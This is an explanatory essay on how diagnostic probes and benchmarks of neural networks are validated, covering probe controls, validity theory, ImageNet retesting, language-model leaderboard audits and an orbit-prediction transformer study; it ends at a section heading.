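# Diagnostic probes and benchmarks: how each is validated when neural network representations are evaluated

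## Probes, benchmarks and what it means for a measurement to be valid

Researchers measure neural networks for two purposes. Diagnostic measures test a hypothesis about what a network has learned, such as whether a language model internally distinguishes singular from plural nouns. Benchmarks rank systems by how well they perform a set of tasks, or help someone decide whether a system is good enough to use. Both produce similar-looking numbers, often percentages, but each requires different evidence of validity. Readers can easily take a score to measure something it was never validated for.

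### Activations and probes

A neural network turns an input into an output in a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them using weights set during training, and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are the network's activations. In a large language model, the activations for one word at one layer typically form a vector of thousands of numbers, called a representation. The numbers are unlabeled, so nobody can tell what a network has learned just by looking at them.

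A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen property from activations. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the procedure: run a trained network on examples with known labels, record the activations at some layer, and fit a classifier to them. The network stays frozen, meaning that its weights do not change while the probe learns. The simplest version is a linear probe, which computes the score

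s(h) = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant.

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the probe predicts whether a noun is plural. Fitting the probe to labelled nouns gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A new noun produces the activations h = (1.2, 0.3), so its score is 2 × 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.6. The score is above zero, so the probe predicts "plural". Another noun produces h = (0.1, 0.9) and a score of −1.2, so the probe predicts "singular". If the probe is right about 180 of 200 nouns that were not in its training data, its accuracy on those nouns is 90%.

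A property's decodability is how well a probe predicts it on unseen examples. Common metrics are accuracy, AUROC and R². AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the property is a quantity, R² is the share of its variation that the probe's predictions account for.

Probing dates from about 2015, when researchers first trained classifiers on word vectors to see which grammatical properties the vectors held. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, counts probes among the most widely used tools for studying the insides of networks, with uses that include finding the layer where a property appears and detecting hidden behaviours. But a probe score is hard to interpret by itself. Belinkov imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. In the toy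 example, if 88% of the nouns are singular, a rule that always answers "singular" would score 88%, only two points below the probe's 90%.

### Benchmarks, and one number with two uses

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare or rank systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, list four components: a prediction problem, a standard dataset with part held back for evaluation, a metric, and a public leaderboard. Their example is MNIST, in which a system identifies handwritten digits in small grey images. Current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy, so MNIST no longer separates good systems from very good ones. Freiesleben and Zezulka trace the format to DARPA, the American military research agency, which adopted it in the late 1980s after years of funding projects that promised a great deal, with no way to tell whether they were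 making progress.

A benchmark score by itself supports an inference only about how well the system would do, on average, on new examples from the same source. Even this inference requires evaluation data that is independent of the system and contains enough examples, drawn independently from one source. Freiesleben and Zezulka argue that any larger conclusion depends on further assumptions, which researchers should state and test.

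A diagnostic needs a different comparison from a ranking. If the claim is that one network's activations carry information about plurals, a score of 70% may be strong evidence when the right comparison case gives 50%, regardless of how other networks score. A ranking needs scores that are comparable across systems and gaps larger than the noise, but how the winning system gets its answers may not matter.

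The same score can be used both to diagnose what a model represents and to rank models against each other. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations* (2026), researchers trained linear probes to predict, on a four-level scale, how strong the evidence behind a medical claim is. In every model the probe did far better than a probe trained on shuffled labels, by about 27 points on average. This supports the claim that each model's activations carry information about the grade. The scores are harder to interpret as a ranking. Across six sizes of the Qwen3 language model, AUROC fell from 75.7 (on a scale of 100) for the version with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.4 for the one with 14 billion, and the smallest model scored highest of all. It would be odd to pick that model to appraise medical papers on this basis. Part of the drop could come from the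 probe, which has more weights to fit in larger models because their activation vectors are usually longer.

Ranking representations by probe score is sometimes justified. Belinkov notes that probing results have helped researchers choose between translation models, and that the order of two representations often stays the same when the probe changes. But the order can reverse when researchers use a measure other than accuracy. A ranking therefore needs its own evidence, even when the diagnostic interpretation of the scores is valid.

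How strongly a benchmark score supports a claim depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) consider a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its score is reasonable evidence that it can answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert, even though the dataset and metric are the same in both cases.

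Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular interpretation or use of a score, so it belongs to that interpretation or use and not to a dataset or metric. The idea comes from psychological testing, where Cronbach and Meehl (1955) wrote in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

### Four claims a probe score may have to support

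For probes, the interpretations come in roughly this order of strength:

1. The property can be decoded from the activations.
2. The network computed something beyond what the input already gives away.
3. The score tracks this property and not something that goes along with it.
4. The network uses the information to produce its output.

A claim that a probe can decode a property from a network's representations needs success on unseen examples and a sensible comparison. One comparison is a null model, a case known to lack the property, where the measure should detect nothing. This is often a network of the same design with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study that showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found "significant" responses because the analysis did not correct for the number of tests. The paper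 tests a version of the language model BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple probe on its activations for 300 film reviews still predicted their sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. Random weights scramble the input without erasing it, so a probe can still detect which words were there. Another control retrains the probe on random labels to measure how much it can memorise.

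Even a clean probing result doesn't show how a model produces a behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a chatbot refusing harmful requests. If a probe predicts refusals from one layer's activations, then refusal is decodable from that layer, but this doesn't show that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both these activations and the refusal.

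**Computation beyond the input.** There is a catch in stating this one. Activations are a function of the input, so they cannot contain more information about a property than the whole input does. The claim has to be about what the network adds to some simple part of the input, and the researcher has to say which part. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the best score obtainable from the simple part the floor, the best score obtainable from the full input the ceiling, and the gap between them the headroom. The useful quantity is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

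U = (probe R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tried this on small networks trained to combine the results of made-up scientific studies. Each study reported an estimated effect and a sampling variance, which measures how noisy the estimate is. To weight the studies correctly, a network also had to infer how much the true effects differed from study to study, which it wasn't given. The probe's target was the total weight the studies should receive, and the simple part of the input was the sampling variances alone. Because Garg had generated the data, the floor and ceiling could be calculated exactly. The experiment is therefore a known-answer test, a constructed case where the correct result is known in advance.

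| | Probe R² | Floor | Ceiling | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data like the training data | 0.64 | 0.01 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Shifted data | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.47 | 0.82 |

The network recovered about the same share of the available information about the target before and after the data changed. Its raw score fell sharply because the new data contained less of that information. The calculated share is only as accurate as the ceiling, which researchers have to estimate outside constructed cases. An estimate that is too low makes the network look better than it is.

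Training a second probe on the input text alone is a check that takes less work. *Do Knowledge and Reasoning Oriented Benchmarks Induce Stable Representation Signatures in LLMs?* (2026) reports a case where a probe could identify which benchmark a question came from using a model's activations, but a matched probe on the prompt did nearly as well.

High decodability can't establish that a score measures the intended property and not a correlate. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) shows why with a simple example. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 if it doesn't, and let N be the same for the food. Consider two scores, T and T + 0.5N. On the second, reviews that praise the service get at least 1, and all the others get at most 0.5. Both scores therefore separate the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but the second also depends on whether the review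 praises the food.

Klein found the same thing in real probes. The training reviews were chosen so that opinions of food and service agreed 90% of the time. Rewriting a review to change only its opinion of the food shifted the "service" score by 54% to 83% of the distance between good and bad service, across the probes on one model whose accuracy was statistically equivalent to the best. Most of the systematic effect went away when the two opinions were uncorrelated in the training data. Klein acknowledges that passing such a test rules out only the influence of correlates that someone thought to name.

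A probe only reads activations, so researchers need an intervention to show that the network uses the information. They deliberately change the activations and check whether the output changes as predicted. Joshi and colleagues caution that this evidence is also limited. If changing a layer changes the refusal rate, the layer affects refusal under the conditions tested, but it may not be the only mechanism or the one that matters for new prompts.

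*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a more detailed list of claims. Its six levels range from "some decoder beats a predictor that ignores the activations" to causal effects on behaviour, and it warns that they do not form a chain of logical implications. The same warning applies here. For example, a network might use a direction in its activations that mixes opinions of food and service. An intervention on that direction would succeed even though the label "service" was wrong. Some philosophers would require more before calling a pattern a representation of something. Harding's criteria, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), are that the activations carry information about the thing, that the system uses this information, and that the activations could in principle misrepresent the thing. The 2025 paper rejects the third criterion as a test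 of whether something is a representation.

### Reliability and kinds of validity evidence

Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same score when repeated. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, and validity is agreement between attempts by methods as different as possible. A probe that gives nearly the same accuracy after retraining on a fresh sample is reliable, but it may be measuring sentence length instead of the intended property. A measurement can also be reliable enough to support one conclusion but not another. In the study of benchmark labels above, a peak at some layer could be statistically significant even if its location were unstable, which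 would make it hard to say where in the network the property is represented.

What a researcher wants a score to measure, as distinct from the score itself, is the construct. Anxiety is a construct, and so is "reasoning" in a language model. Psychologists have several kinds of evidence for linking scores to constructs:

- *Content evidence* concerns whether the items are a fair sample of the relevant material. An arithmetic exam with no division questions has a problem here.
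- *Criterion evidence* concerns whether the score predicts or agrees with some outcome of interest. Cronbach and Meehl mention an employer who doesn't care whether workers can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because it may predict something the employer does care about.
- *Convergent evidence* is agreement with other measures of the same construct. In an invented example from the same paper, a supposed test of anxiety correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale.
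- *Discriminant evidence* shows that the score does not respond to a different property once the intended one is held fixed. In psychology the usual sign of trouble is a high correlation with a test of something else.

A 1930s test of social intelligence is the classic failure on that last count. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed its results and found that three of its subtests correlated only .23 to .31 with one another, while the subtest on recognising mental states correlated .47 with a vocabulary test. The data did not support the existence of a separate ability called social intelligence.

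Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, treated all of these, along with the consequences of using a score, as parts of one judgement about what the score means. He named two general ways that judgement can go wrong. A test can leave out part of the construct, or it can respond to things outside it, as Klein's "service" probes do. A history exam has this second fault when it demands so much reading that it penalises poor readers who know the history.

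This evidence usually doesn't yield a single validity coefficient. At best it gives bounds. Cronbach and Meehl take a supposed creativity test that correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge. If creativity is by definition independent of such knowledge, at least 16% of the test's reliable variance (.40 squared) is irrelevant to creativity. A correlation of .60 with a laboratory task that calls for some creativity would suggest, tentatively, that at least 36% is relevant. The relevant share would then be between 36% and 84%.

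### Rival accounts of validity

Validity theorists disagree about what validation establishes. For Cronbach and Meehl, a construct gets its meaning from a "nomological network" of laws connecting it to other constructs and to things people can observe, and a test is valid to the extent that its scores behave as those laws predict. In Messick's inferential account, which Michael Kane later refined, validation must support the step from a score to a conclusion or an action. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The concept of validity*, thought both approaches misunderstood what validity is. On their causal account, a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

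Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares the causal, inferential and nomological accounts of validity for language models. The causal account has to explain what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning, beyond behaving in certain ways. The inferential account says little about what reasoning is. Freiesleben prefers nomological networks, despite Borsboom's objection that hardly any psychological term can be identified by its place in such a network. He replies that psychology's networks are sparse because testing the same people on many things is difficult, whereas running another benchmark on the same model is easy. He seems right about that difference, but he also suggests starting from a network drawn up for human abilities, and whether it carries over to language models is an open question.

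The dispute matters most for broad constructs like reasoning and may not matter much for narrow properties. For example, if rewriting a comment about the soup moves a score labeled "service" most of the way from bad to good, all three camps have grounds to reject that label.

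## ImageNet and language-model leaderboards: how a ranking is validated

A leaderboard can be useful even if nobody agrees on what reasoning or vision is. If it is only used to rank systems, validating it mainly means checking whether the ranking stays the same when details that shouldn't matter change, such as the particular questions in the test. The best-known check of this kind comes from image recognition.

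### Rebuilding the ImageNet test set

The ImageNet challenge uses photographs from 1,000 classes. A system's top-1 accuracy is how often its first guess at an image's class is right. By 2019 researchers had been tuning systems against the same test images for almost a decade, so the systems might have fit those images in particular. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tested this by building a second test set the way the original team had built the first.

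The researchers took candidate images from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the original ImageNet images. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to select the images that showed a given class from grids of 48. At least ten workers saw each image, and the share who selected it is its selection frequency. The grids also included some of the original test images, so the researchers could estimate selection frequencies for the original test set and choose 10,000 new images with similar frequencies.

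Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The order of the models hardly changed. These are five of the models they tested:

| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet (large) | 82.9 | 72.2 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet-A (large) | 82.5 | 72.2 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 67.0 | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2 | 61.9 | 43 | 44 |
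| AlexNet | 56.5 | 44.0 | 64 | 64 |

A straight line fits the results well: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2. Because the slope is above 1, better models tended to lose slightly less. If tuning had fitted the models to the old images, the later models, which followed more rounds of tuning, should have lost more. Recht and colleagues therefore think overfitting is an unlikely cause, although they can't rule out a kind that causes about the same drop in every model. Sampling error can't explain the drop either, since with 10,000 images it is at most about one percentage point.

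That leaves the images themselves. The researchers made two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, changing only how strongly the workers had to agree:

| How they chose the images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original test | 0.73 | −11.8 |
| Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 |
| The ten highest in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 |

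All three sets hold correctly labelled photographs from the same source, but average accuracy varies by 14 points depending on which set is used. That is about the full range among the convolutional networks that came after AlexNet. A model's score, such as 83% accuracy at recognising objects, therefore depends partly on how the test's makers filtered their photographs. The filter affected the ranking of models much less, as old and new accuracies fell close to a straight line on all three sets.

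Recht and colleagues give a simple mathematical picture of how this could happen. Suppose each model has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². If a model gets an image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then its accuracy on the whole test is

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

For any μ and σ, this increases with s, so a harder test lowers every score but keeps the models in the same order. With σ = 0, models of skill 1 and 0.5 score 84% and 69% when μ is 0, and 69% and 50% when μ is 0.5. Recht and colleagues offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It assumes that one number captures everything relevant about a model. If models also differ in something else, such as familiarity with the test's format, a new test can change their order.

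The ranking was also only approximate. PNASNet fell from first to third and NASNet-A rose from fourth to first, but both scored 72.2% on the new images, with an uncertainty of about one percentage point either way. The experiment gives good reason to trust the order of models several points apart, but not the order of models that are nearly tied.

### Guiding development and certifying readiness

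Koyejo, in *Compass and certificate*, uses the ImageNet result to distinguish two uses of a benchmark. A "compass" guides development, so researchers need higher scores to go with better systems but can tolerate unreliable absolute scores. A "certificate" is evidence that a system is ready for use, so its absolute score has to be meaningful in the setting where people will use it. Evaluators of social programmes have had names for these two uses since 1967, when Michael Scriven distinguished formative evaluation, done to improve something, from summative evaluation, done to judge it.

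Koyejo argues that the second use needs stronger evidence because wrongly certifying a system on the basis of a benchmark harms people who had no part in the measurement, whereas a development team that misreads a benchmark wastes a training run. Regulators are in the hardest position because they often have to rely on public evidence gathered in advance, while a product team can run a pilot before it commits. Developers also optimise for whatever threshold the rule contains.

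Koyejo warns against applying a score made for one use to another without new evidence. Some cases fall in between, such as a company choosing between two suppliers. It only needs a ranking, but a bad choice may harm its customers, so it would need to know that the order holds on its own tasks. It couldn't assume this from the ImageNet result, which Koyejo calls "a proof of possibility, not a theorem about benchmarks".

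Freiesleben and Zezulka set out what else has to be true before a score or rank supports a larger conclusion. The first step, to new examples from the same source, needs the independence and sample-size conditions described earlier. Further steps need more:

| Conclusion | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| The result carries over to related benchmarks | Performance is stable across related problems and data, and scores on one metric are informative about others |
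| It carries over to the task in general | The test problem captures the task, the data represent its classes, and the metric reflects success |
| The best score is close to the best possible | The models are diverse, the dataset is large, and it includes the relevant features |
| Someone should act on it | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

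ImageNet rankings pass the first of these steps fairly well, but absolute scores don't. Freiesleben and Zezulka cite an experiment in which researchers trained six well-known image-recognition methods on ImageNot, a dataset built as an alternative to ImageNet, and found that the gains from one method to the next were similar to those on ImageNet.

An ImageNet ranking is weaker evidence of how well models classify images in general. About 20% of ImageNet photographs have several plausible labels, but only one is counted as correct in the dataset. To compensate, the official challenge counted an answer as right if that label was among the system's five guesses. A system could then get full marks for a picture of a miniature schnauzer even if its other four guesses were "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan". When experts allowed several labels per image, the gains from one model to the next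 shrank. The choice of metric can therefore change the size of a model's lead even when the ranking stays the same.

### What 445 language-model benchmarks leave out

Few language-model benchmarks have had this much scrutiny. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 expert reviewers go through 445 articles that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The main findings were:

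- 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 12.3% took their questions only from data that was easy to get, and another 27.0% did so in part.
- 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks.
- 53.4% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

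Convenient data can subtly distort a score. Bean and colleagues mention AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score wouldn't predict how well it handles large numbers.

They recommend that benchmark designers define precisely what the benchmark is meant to measure, keep unrelated skills out of the score, and sample tasks that represent the whole range. They also recommend that designers disclose the limits of reused data, check whether models have already seen the questions, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and state why the benchmark is valid. As a worked example, they judge GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, to be generally valid as a test of grade-school maths, but want more clarity when people interpret it more broadly as a test of "logical reasoning".

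The percentages are approximate because one reviewer coded most of the articles alone, and agreement on the 46 that two people read was moderate (.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without publishing at these conferences. Most of the defects affect what a score means more than they affect the order of models, since a benchmark with a vague definition could still rank models consistently. Missing statistics directly undermine a ranking, because readers can't tell whether a lead is real or due to luck.

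### What can break an ordering

**Training on the test task.** Developers can prepare a model for a kind of test without showing it the questions. They might add multiple-choice questions to the training data, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark results. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) show in *Training on the Test Task* that this distorts comparisons between models, though they don't consider it cheating. They tested 56 language models on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. With equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model, training it a little further on the same task-relevant data. The newer models' lead shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

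Two other experiments support this explanation. Fine-tuning only the older models gave them a lead of about the same size over the versions that weren't fine-tuned. And on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no apparent advantage until the researchers rewrote the tests in MMLU's multiple-choice style. Memorised answers can't easily explain this, because the questions were the same in both versions.

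The proposed remedy is to give every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that benchmarks of similar skills often rank models in contradictory orders, and that the orders agree much better after this fine-tuning. They also reported that strong disagreement within a single family of models turned into near-perfect agreement. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes a version that needs no task-specific training data. This version brought the rankings on GSM8K and MathQA closer together and did not change a pair of rankings that already agreed.

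However, the adjusted ranking compares what models could do after equal practice. Someone who will use a model as released may care more about the unadjusted score, especially if their work resembles the test.

Two reasoning benchmarks may also rank models in the same order because larger models do better on both, in which case their agreement isn't much evidence that either measures reasoning. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that the underlying "capability" researchers extract from many benchmark scores is often a stand-in for model size.

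A benchmark is contaminated when its questions get into a model's training data. This changes the ranking only if it helps some models more than others, which seems likely. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, how much a model memorises a test depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the answers would reduce its training error. The same leaked questions could therefore raise one model's score a lot and barely affect another's. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Position* that most language models have no public figures on the overlap between training and test data, and that third parties can't measure it directly without access to the training data.

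**Saturation.** When the best models all score about the same, a benchmark can't rank them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score anyone seems able to reach. They measure the first condition with an index based on the gap between the first and fifth models:

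index = exp(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference

An index near 1 means the gap is tiny compared with the noise. Of 60 language-model benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. Benchmarks with larger test sets tended to be less saturated, and older ones more saturated. Saturation did not differ detectably between benchmarks with private and public test questions, but only four of the 60 had private questions, so the comparison is weak.

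The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. They replace the number of questions with its square root so that very large test sets don't dominate. Suppose the top model scores 90% and the fifth 86% on 10,000 questions. The formula treats these as 100 questions and gives an index of 0.47, which they class as moderate. With all 10,000 questions counted, the index is practically zero. Across the 60 benchmarks, only 18.3% stayed in the same category when the researchers used the full number, although the order from least to most saturated was similar (a correlation of 0.92). As with ImageNet accuracy, the ranking is more reliable than the individual values.

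When the top models all score near the ceiling of a valid benchmark, this saturation may also mean that they have mastered the task.

The difference between two models' scores can be too small to distinguish from noise. Suppose two models score 80% and 82% on separate samples of 1,000 questions. The standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so the gap would have to be about 3.4 points to pass the usual significance test. Comparing models question by question on the same test can detect smaller gaps.

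Oh (2026), in *Position*, examines what people usually take "state of the art" to mean, beyond a higher average. He compared pairs of top models on ten public leaderboards, covering language, speech, vision, video, tables and time series, and applied three tests to the model with the better average:

1. Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of the lead from task to task.
2. It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
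3. Reversing the result would take the removal of more than a fifth of the tasks.

More than half of the comparisons failed at least one test. Failure rates ranged from 39% for a version of MMLU to 75% for one time-series leaderboard. On that version of MMLU, the first model led the second by 0.08%. Comparisons were least likely to pass the tests among the top ten models, where most claims of being the best are made.

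Failing one of these tests doesn't show that a ranking is wrong. The third test is quite demanding because it removes whichever tasks favour the leader most. Oh accepts that winning on a minority of tasks may be fine if a user cares only about average performance. He also ran an ordinary significance test, which is more informative about noise. On a speech-recognition leaderboard with eight datasets, only 9% of the comparisons between top models were significant.

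An average also depends on how much each task counts. In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) examined a leaderboard that combined six benchmarks. Two of them, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked models almost identically (a correlation of 0.96), so the average in effect counted the same thing twice. The six scores together carried about as much independent information as two. When the researchers weighted the benchmarks at random, the top model changed 38% of the time. The model that led under equal weights ranked 441st of 4,576 on the MATH benchmark.

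### ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all of its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%, and that ARC Prize verified the result. That run used a test setup adapted for OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026).

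Astra's score of 100% is important because it shows that the model can solve this test with suitable support. It doesn't show that Astra is better than Fable, because these figures include no Fable score on a setup adapted for Anthropic's models. Putting 100% and 79% in one column would rank two models that were tested under different conditions.

Only the standard-setup scores are directly comparable, and there Fable leads by 8.7 points. This supports ranking Fable higher for someone who will use both models in a similar setup, if the gap is larger than the variation between runs. It is weaker evidence about which model reasons better in general, because changing the setup moved Astra's score by 29.7 points, more than three times Fable's lead, and the standard setup may suit one model better. Neither score is enough to show that a model will do well on an unfamiliar job outside the test,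 since that would take evidence from the job itself.

### Linear evaluation and the GLUE diagnostic set

Some instruments are both diagnostics and rankings. Examples include Brain-Score, which ranks vision models partly by how well their activations predict brain recordings, and benchmarks that rank interpretability tools. A more common example is linear evaluation, a standard way to compare methods for training image encoders (networks that turn images into representations). Researchers freeze each encoder, train a linear probe on its activations to predict ImageNet classes, and rank the encoders by their probes' accuracy.

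The ImageNet linear probe is a diagnostic that tests whether an image's class can be decoded linearly from an encoder's activations. If it is used to rank encoders, the ranking should predict which encoder will be most useful. But people often use encoders in other ways, such as fine-tuning the whole network or applying it to another task like finding objects in a scene.

How well an ImageNet ranking predicts usefulness depends on the task. In *How Well Do Self-Supervised Models Transfer?*, Ericsson, Gouk and Hospedales (2021) tested 13 encoders, trained without human labels, on 40 tasks. ImageNet accuracy was highly correlated with performance on other recognition tasks with many labelled examples. The correlation was weaker for recognition tasks with few labelled examples, for object detection, and for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel.

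Fine-tuning can reverse a ranking based on linear evaluation. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained encoders to reconstruct images from which most of the patches had been hidden. A rival method, MoCo v3, did better under linear evaluation. But when the researchers also trained some of the encoder's layers, their method was more accurate in every comparison, by 2.6 points with the last four blocks of layers trained. Training just one block raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%, so the encoder evidently held useful information that a linear probe couldn't extract. Linear evaluation is therefore a risky way to choose an encoder for fine-tuning, though it is reasonable if the encoder will be used with a simple classifier and many labels.

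GLUE, a set of nine language-understanding tasks with a public leaderboard, came with a separate diagnostic set of about 1,100 sentence pairs. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) wrote the pairs and labelled them with the linguistic phenomena involved, such as double negation or knowledge of the world. For each pair, a system decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

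Wang and colleagues intended the GLUE diagnostic set for analysing errors, comparing models qualitatively and developing harder examples, not as a benchmark. They had picked the examples by hand to cover particular phenomena, so they didn't expect scores to reflect overall performance or success in applications. They advised comparing different models on the same category, but not one model's scores across categories. A model may score lower on negation than on quantifiers just because the negation examples are harder. The GLUE leaderboard follows this advice only in part. It shows a single diagnostic score for each system beside the task scores, but leaves it out of the average that determines the ranking.

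## Planet orbits, taxi routes and evolved images: high scores with unexpected internals

A near-perfect score on a task is weak evidence about how a network gets its answers. In three experiments, researchers searched networks that performed almost perfectly for the structure a person might expect behind that performance: Newton's law of gravity, a street map, or the symmetry of a face. They mostly didn't find it. How much this shows depends on whether their methods would have detected the structure if it had been there.

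### A transformer trained on planetary orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict each planet's next position, using 10 million sequences of positions from simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its R² was above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to get here because planets move little between observations. Guessing that a planet stays where it is would score about 0.998, measured against each orbit's average position. The transformer's squared error one step ahead was still about 6,000 times smaller than that guess's.

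Kepler could also predict orbits very accurately. Newton's laws went further because they explained the orbits and applied to other problems. To find out whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's laws, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". Despite its name, it doesn't read activations as ordinary probes do. It retrains the network on small new tasks and examines how the network generalises. (A network's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some generalisations over others when the data allow several.) The procedure has five steps:

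1. Choose the structure to test for, which assigns a state to every input. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up many small tasks in which the answer depends only on the state. The orbit experiment used 100 tasks with 100 examples each.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the network on each task.
4. Collect every copy's predictions on the same new inputs.
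5. Check whether inputs in the same state get the same predictions, and whether inputs in different states get different ones.

The last step is easiest to see in a world with only a few states. Suppose a counter moves left and right along a line of five squares, and each made-up task labels every square 0 or 1 at random. Two sequences of moves that both end on square 3 should get the same label from every copy of the network. Sequences that end on squares 3 and 4 should often get different labels. This gives two scores:

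respecting state = P(same prediction, given the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same prediction, given different states)

The published scores are rescaled so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Both scores are necessary because a network that gives every input the same label respects state perfectly but does not distinguish between states.

Orbits have infinitely many states, so the researchers compared the transformer with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state. If the transformer generalised from the Newtonian state, it would make similar predictions for two orbits whenever the oracle did. Instead, it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for nearly identical ones.

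The researchers also fine-tuned the transformer to predict the strength of the gravitational force. They then used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, on its predictions. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. Five searches on different samples gave five other formulas, including:

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

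F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

The same search recovered Newton's law all five times from the predictions of an oracle.

This is good evidence that the transformer's force predictions did not follow Newton's law. Vafa and colleagues go further and say the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But all five samples came from one fine-tuned network and one test set, so the variety of formulas may only mean that no short formula fitted its predictions well.

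The oracle also had the advantage of receiving the masses, while the transformer had to infer them from positions. A planet's mass is hard to infer this way because it has almost no effect on the planet's own orbit around a much heavier sun. The researchers reduced this problem by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. They also trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the formula they recovered from it, F ∝ m₁/eʳ, was still wrong.

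A follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), traced the failure to the design of the transformer. The original experiment had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were close together in space, and it never fully did. Simple biases toward smooth and stable representations of space, and toward relying on the recent past, were enough for a transformer to learn the Newtonian model. The orbit result is therefore evidence about one way of building a transformer, not about learning from prediction in general. Vafa and colleagues had also tried continuous coordinates but chose bins because they gave better predictions, though this choice may have made Newton's laws harder to learn.

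### Taxi routes through Manhattan

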